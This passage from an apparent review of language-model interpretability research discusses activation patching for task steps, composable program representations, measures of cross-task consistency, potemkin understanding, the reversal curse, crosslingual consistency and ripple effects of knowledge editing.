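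They also tested whether the full task's activation contains a reusable vector for each step. They averaged the activation over prompts for the full task, patched it into bare prompts for one step, and calculated

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the patch} - \text{accuracy without examples}}{\text{accuracy with examples} - \text{accuracy without examples}}$$

A strength of 1 means that the patch works as well as real examples of that step. For six of the tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

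| Full task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then capitalise | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Country's capital, then lower case | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Opposite, then Spanish | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Last item in a list, then its capital | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Adjective in a list, then its opposite | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| Last item in a list, then its first letter | 0.29 | 1.01 |

Zhipeng Yang and colleagues take the average of 0.66 as evidence that the steps have separate vectors, but in every row only one of the two steps transfers well. A single vector for the whole task would also explain the high scores in the bottom three rows more simply. The test for the second step gives the model one word, such as "France", which is already the last item in a list of one, so this vector would pass even if it couldn't be separated into steps.

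The top three rows are better evidence. A vector for the whole task should turn "fast" into "Slow", which is wrong when the test requires only the opposite. The score of 0.92 suggests that at the best layer for this test, the activation mostly represents "give the opposite" and not yet "capitalise".

Logit lens readouts are consistent with this, with the intermediate answer peaking in the middle layers before the final answer overtakes it. As with two-hop questions, this order alone doesn't show that the model uses the intermediate answer to get the final one. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose tasks with clearly different steps, which are easier to separate. On 69 more realistic prompts with several requirements each, requirements about output format took effect fairly sharply, between layers 17 and 20 of a Qwen model, while those about tone or what to include took effect gradually,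 with no clear boundary.

### A program as a sum of parts

Code allows a stricter test, because the same function can be written in many languages and a computer can check the result. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, propose that a model about to write a program represents it as a sum:

$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(\text{function}) + Z_L(\text{language}) + Z_S(\text{strategy})$$

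The function is what the program computes, such as the sum of a number's digits. The language might be Java or Rust, and the strategy is either iteration (a loop) or recursion (a function that calls itself). $Z_0$ is what all such prompts have in common.

To find a place to look for this state, the researchers wrote prompts that each described a program and ended with the same formatting instruction. They let the model read the whole prompt, then blocked its access to the description before it wrote any code. The model could succeed only by using what it had already stored at the closing instruction.

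One study screened 26 models on 310 tasks (31 functions in each of 10 languages). The best coding models still wrote many correct programs, as if they had converted the description into a form they could work from. These models also tended to be newer and to combine full attention with layers that attend only to nearby tokens or keep a running summary. These layers can't always access the description, so the architecture may encourage this conversion as much as coding skill does.

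### Cancelling the language

To change a program from adding digits to multiplying them, the researchers need $Z_F(\text{product}) - Z_F(\text{sum})$. They can't observe either part on its own, but they can subtract the states for two prompts in the same language:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&[Z_0 + Z_F(\text{product}) + Z_L(\text{Rust})] - [Z_0 + Z_F(\text{sum}) + Z_L(\text{Rust})] \\
&\quad = Z_F(\text{product}) - Z_F(\text{sum})
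\end{aligned}
$$

Rust cancels, along with everything else the two prompts share. Adding the difference to a prompt for summing digits in Java should then give

$$Z_0 + Z_F(\text{sum}) + Z_L(\text{Java}) + [Z_F(\text{product}) - Z_F(\text{sum})] = Z_0 + Z_F(\text{product}) + Z_L(\text{Java})$$

which is the state for multiplying digits in Java. The researchers average the difference over several languages and leave Java out. If the model had a separate representation of "sum in Rust", the subtraction would leave something specific to Rust, and there would be no reason for it to work in Java.

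They applied these edits to the keys and values that later tokens read from the closing instruction. Three tests demand progressively more of the sum:

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the researchers add |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Sum the digits, in Java | The change from sum to product |
| Installation | Java, but no function | The change from no function to product |
| Composition | Neither a function nor a language | A function edit and a language edit, estimated separately |

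In each case, the model should write a Java program that multiplies digits, and the program has to pass six unit tests.

Christensen and colleagues ran the tests on Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B, and on RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries all information forward in a fixed-size state. Edits taken only from other languages had most of the effect of edits from the same language. Adding a function edit to a language edit also worked well, even though the prompt specified neither the function nor the language. This is a stronger result than the sums of function vectors, because the model has to write a whole working program rather than one word.

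Combining function, language and strategy was much harder. One reason may be that strategy isn't fully separate from language. When the researchers took the edit for "iteration" from Haskell and applied it to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote Java that processed the digits as a stream, in a style closer to Haskell. It wrote different code when asked for iteration in words. The subtraction evidently hadn't removed all of the Haskell from the edit.

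The edits failed on the control model, Pythia 6.9B, which is older and had little training on code. This shows that the method doesn't work on every language model, but little else, since Pythia would struggle to write the programs anyway.

The other models, three transformers, were a favourable sample because they did best in the screen. The researchers also used only four functions that these models could still write without access to the description. All four functions loop over the digits of a number and return their sum, their product, the sum of their squares or the count of even digits. The results therefore show that some strong models can represent simple programs this way, but give little evidence of how common this is.

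The prompts were also very similar, with identical descriptions of each function. When the researchers reworded them, most edits still worked but the success rate fell. Averaging over several wordings seemed to help.

Another concern is that the state might store only a piece of code. To test this, the researchers showed each model an example program, then blocked access to it and asked for the same function in the same language. With the example visible, Gemma 4 31B copied it exactly in 39 of 40 cases. Without access, it produced 31 correct programs and no exact copies. With RWKV, however, transplanting the state into a new prompt gave exact copies in 35 of 40 cases, so a recurrent state can apparently hold the program's text as well as its function.

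### Same loss, different result

The edits mostly failed on Mistral Small 3.2, another large model. That could mean Mistral represents each program as a whole, or that it stores the parts somewhere else.

A toy experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a model represents the task itself in a reusable form. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of symbols. Each string came from one of three "functions", which set the statistical pattern, and one of eight "languages", which set the tokens used to write it. One kind of model could attend only to the eight most recent positions in each layer, and the other could attend to everything. Both kinds reached next-token prediction losses within about 0.001 nats of the best possible.

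On the composition test, the model with limited attention scored 0.99 and the one with full attention scored 0.09. But the model with full attention scored only 0.08 even without any edit, when the researchers gave it a prompt for the right function and language and then blocked access to that prompt. It had stored almost nothing at the positions they edited, presumably because it could always look back at the prompt. Its score on the composition test shows that it had no usable representation at those positions, but not whether it had one elsewhere.

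This caution is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since researchers can always explain a failed edit by saying they looked in the wrong place. Stronger evidence against the theory would be a model that still writes correct code with the description blocked, and in which edits from the same language work but edits from other languages fail. That model would have the information in the right place, but in a form tied to the language. The Mistral result is inconclusive because the model's coding ability collapsed when the researchers blocked the description.

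The toy model also suggests why training might favour shared parts. Suppose a function takes 10 dimensions to represent, and each of 20 languages needs another 5. Storing the function separately for every language takes $20 \times (10 + 5) = 300$ dimensions, while storing it once takes $10 + 20 \times 5 = 110$. Christensen and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the same pressure shaped the large models.

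### How far the sum holds

If functions were points in a simple space, a change such as "square the result" would be the same step from every point. Christensen and colleagues tested this with four changes, including squaring and doubling, applied to five digit functions. They estimated the step for each change from prompts with a different function, language and wording, which makes this their strictest test of reuse.

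| Model | Correct programs out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13B | 111 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 71 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 |

Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never produced the right program, so even 48 successes are well above chance. Still, the sum is clearly only an approximation. In a related experiment on Gemma 4 31B, a squaring edit worked only within a limited range of strengths. As the state moved gradually from one function's to another's, the model at first kept writing the old function, went through a short stretch where more of its programs were broken, and then switched to the new one.

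The edit can affect a program even when the program fails. Of RWKV's 49 failed programs, 48 visibly contained the intended modification, but the model had incorporated it incorrectly.

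## Does knowledge shown in one task carry over to another?

RWKV's failed programs suggest that a model can have a reusable representation of something and still get the task wrong. Researchers test how well knowledge carries over by comparing a model's answers on different tasks that depend on the same fact or concept.

### Measuring consistency between tasks

Suppose task A is to name a celebrity's mother, and task B is to name the mother's famous child. Cross-task consistency is the share of facts the model gets right in A for which it also gives a compatible answer in B:

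$$C(A \to B) = \frac{\text{right in A and compatible in B}}{\text{right in A}}$$

Here are three imaginary models, each tested on 100 facts. Raw agreement is the share of facts that a model gets right in both tasks or wrong in both.

| Model | Right in A | Right in B | Right in both | Raw agreement | $C(A \to B)$ | Right in B when wrong in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 90% | 95% | 5 of 5 |
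| 2 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 90% | 5 of 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 60% | 56% | 0 of 10 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same raw agreement, but success in A predicts success in B only in Model 2. Model 1's agreement and consistency score are high because it is very accurate at both tasks, so the consistency score means little without the last column.

Model 3 looks inconsistent because B is harder for it. It gets only 50 facts right in B, so its score can't be higher than 50/90. Its consistency in the other direction, from B to A, is 100%.

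Some tasks are also easy to guess. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, correct for this with

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

where $p$ is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 80% becomes 0.6 on a true-or-false question and 0.73 on a question with four options.

### Producing an answer and judging it

In 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, measured how often this happens. A model that called every answer correct would look perfectly consistent, so on some tasks they had the model write both a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, then judge them. On other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order.

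GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time, GPT-3.5 79.1%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia but only 62% on a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. The puzzle score probably understates its consistency. If GPT-4 produces an equation that totals 61 instead of the target 52, and then correctly labels it wrong, the result counts as a contradiction.

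Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca on its own consistent pairs of answers and judgements, without labels showing which answers were correct. Its consistency rose to 93%, and its answers and judgements both became more accurate.

Newer models still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 12 tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. When asked to give a valid example of a concept and then judge it, the models averaged 0.89 after correction for chance. For deliberately invalid examples, they averaged 0.67. When asked to give a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judge it, they did no better than chance (−0.08).

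The study also found that more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a physician-confirmed set. This is fairly weak evidence against treating self-consistency as a sign of reliability. The pattern appears only when comparing the ten models with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. The link also became much weaker without the incomplete-explanation test. That test closely resembles one of the common mistakes, which is to give roughly correct advice but leave out a safety warning. A general tendency to say yes could also raise a model's consistency, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated that tendency from consistency.

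Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one depends on the task. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. The model produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. The gap remained with more reasoning effort.

In mathematical reasoning, judging a solution can be harder than producing one. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes reasoning models that solve problems well but can fail badly at spotting trivial flaws in a solution whose final answer is right. The models can't find these flaws by solving the problem themselves and comparing final answers, because the answers match.

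*UQ* (2025) reports that the gap between models' ability to answer questions and their ability to validate answers widens as they become more capable. However, the models in the study judged answers from other models, so the widening gap doesn't mean that more capable models contradict themselves more.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, write a verse that doesn't follow it, and then recognise that the verse doesn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. They argue that exams can test people's understanding because someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one, and that this may not be true of language models.

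They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. These are their results on the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
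| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers scaled the first rate so that guessing scores 1, which makes it twice the share of wrong answers. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of examples.

The main difficulty is that using a concept may be harder than defining it, as with Model 3. Definitions are common in training text, and a slant rhyme depends on sounds, which aren't part of a text model's input. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores from people on the same tasks would be more convincing.

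They also tried a stricter entry requirement, under which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that met it were only modestly more likely to get all ten further questions right. But that is a demanding target, since a model that gets each question right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

To test whether the models misunderstood concepts consistently, the researchers had them produce examples and non-examples and then classify their own output. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, and those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, about 2%. Yet R1 made about as many mistakes as the other models when applying the concepts, so a model can give almost perfectly consistent answers and still misapply a concept it has defined correctly.

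The 2026 study included a similar test, which allows a rough comparison over time. The 2025 models averaged 0.78 after the correction for chance, and the 2026 average for valid and invalid examples together is also 0.78. The concepts and models differ, but these results show no sign that the gap has narrowed.

### Asking for a fact backwards

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. Some facts gave a description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others gave the name first. When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time for the description-first facts and never for the name-first facts.

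Training on 30 paraphrases of each fact didn't help the model reverse the facts, nor did training on examples of other facts in both orders. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. However, models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

The same study tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When the researchers gave it the parent's name, it identified the child in only 33% of those pairs, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. The 33% is a cross-task consistency score, since the test covered only pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself. But most of the parents are much less famous than their children, so the reverse question was probably harder. GPT-4 may also have withheld information about private individuals, although base models,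 which are not trained to do that, showed the same asymmetry.

The gap is much smaller in a newer test. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built questions from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia and tested 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it. Without thinking first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions about its stored facts. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

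This isn't a like-for-like comparison with GPT-4, because the facts are different and many of them probably appear in both orders in the training data. When researchers control the training data, the original problem remains. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), a model that had learned the name of Alice's husband still couldn't name his wife. Its accuracy stayed at zero until the researchers added training questions such as "Who is the wife of Alice's husband?", which raised it to nearly 50%.

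Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and struggle only to recall it, but this doesn't quite follow, because a model can answer a multiple-choice reverse question using only the forward direction. For example, if the question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and one option is Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis", recall where the band first played, and check that it matches. Thinking may help in the same way, if the model writes down candidates and checks each one.

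In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, models had learned what an inverse relation means but failed to reverse facts because of the order in which they had seen the words. Training on both orders nearly eliminated these failures. Some apparent failures aren't real, however. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two ends of a fact doesn't always give a valid question. For example, knowing that a whale is a mammal doesn't determine which animal to name when asked for a mammal.

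### The same fact in another language

On MultiLoKo, even the best models often answered a question correctly in one language but not in another. This may be partly because they fail to match an entity's names across languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that models rarely recall a fact consistently when this matching fails, and that matching correlates strongly with consistent answers. Prompts that improved the matching also made answers more consistent, so the correlation probably isn't explained only by models having seen more text about well-known entities in every language.

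Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, also examined both answers and activations. Consistency across languages depended on their families and scripts, and there was a bottleneck at a particular layer. Activation patching showed promise for improving consistency without retraining.

Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily bring greater consistency. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts et al., 2026) compares training methods using 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in training, but another method improved consistency most, and that method didn't carry over to free-form answers. A reinforcement-learning method that pooled rewards across languages carried over best when the starting model was multilingual, and it was associated with less language-specific processing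 inside the network. This is consistent with the model sharing more of its representations across languages, though it doesn't prove that the sharing caused the improvement. Because the study compares training methods rather than older and newer models, it can't show whether the gap has narrowed in commercial systems.

### Changing a fact and checking what follows

If a model is edited so that Lou Pearlman, an American music manager, is a citizen of India, its answer about the capital of his country should also change. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) gives this example from MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests for such related changes. A second edit in the example moves India's capital to Taloga, so the answer to this two-hop question should change from Washington to Taloga.

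*MQuAKE* (2023) tested several editing methods on GPT-J with 1,868 real-world changes. Apart from fine-tuning, every method made the model recall the new facts almost perfectly. But the edited models did much worse on multi-hop questions than the original model. Writing out the steps helped substantially, and making more edits at once made the results worse.

Researchers call these knock-on changes ripple effects. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) used both MQuAKE and RippleEdits, a dataset with separate sets of edits to popular, random and recently added entities. It added worked examples of reasoning to the prompt so the model could reason in writing from the new fact to its consequences.

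Overall scores don't show where an edited fact fails, so *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 questions that need the edited fact first from 359 that need it second. In Shi's tests of AlphaEdit, the order made a large difference.

Better editing methods have improved the scores. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that beat the strongest alternative by 9.4% on Llama 3 8B, with larger gains on longer chains. The test had only 200 cases, and the scoring is lenient. An edited model passes if it assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one. For example, it would pass if it gave the new answer, "Taloga", a probability of 2% and the old answer, "Washington", 1%, even if it gave "Mumbai" 50%.

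An update can also change a model's answers to one kind of question but not another. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then on a different cure. The models stopped naming the old cure, but when asked whether each cure was correct, they tended to answer yes to both.

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using weekly music charts. Both models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. This is weaker evidence about updates, because last week's chart doesn't become false when a new one comes out. The models may just have confused neighbouring weeks.

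### How shared knowledge can give conflicting answers

A single store of knowledge could account for both cures. Suppose the model links the disease to the old cure with a strength of 0.6 and to the new one with a strength of 0.9. Suppose also that it names the cure with the strongest link when asked for a cure, but answers yes to any cure with a link above 0.5 when asked whether that cure is correct. It would then name only the new cure but accept both, even though both tasks use the same links. This is only a possible explanation, since Davidson and colleagues measured answers, not activations.

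The swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Claude is more direct evidence, because it changed Claude's answers about the passage's language but not the language in which Claude continued it. But the researchers caused that conflict, so the result shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how often they occur without intervention.

### How separate knowledge can give matching answers

A model can also store the same fact twice and answer consistently from the two copies. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for this in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They compared ordinary next-word training with two methods that train the model to fill in hidden words. On a simple artificial dataset, these methods raised accuracy on reverse questions to 99.5% and 100%. On facts about fictional celebrities, they reached 45% and 86%.

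The methods worked only if training sometimes hid the name at the start of the fact; otherwise, accuracy on reverse questions fell to zero. To fill in that name, the model has to predict it from the description, as the reverse question also requires. So the model may have learned the description-to-name direction separately.

The activations seem to support this. The researchers compared the states of the MLP blocks at the point where the model supplies the answer, and found that the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With one of the methods, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the gap between those states from the gap between the states for two unrelated facts. With the other method, the probe mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same person.

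However, the model is about to produce the name in one state and the description in the other, so the states would differ somewhat even if both came from a single stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues reasonably expected a shared fact to make the two states at least more similar than those for unrelated facts. But their tests can't detect a non-linear link between the two directions, and they didn't test whether changing a fact in one direction changes the answer in the other.
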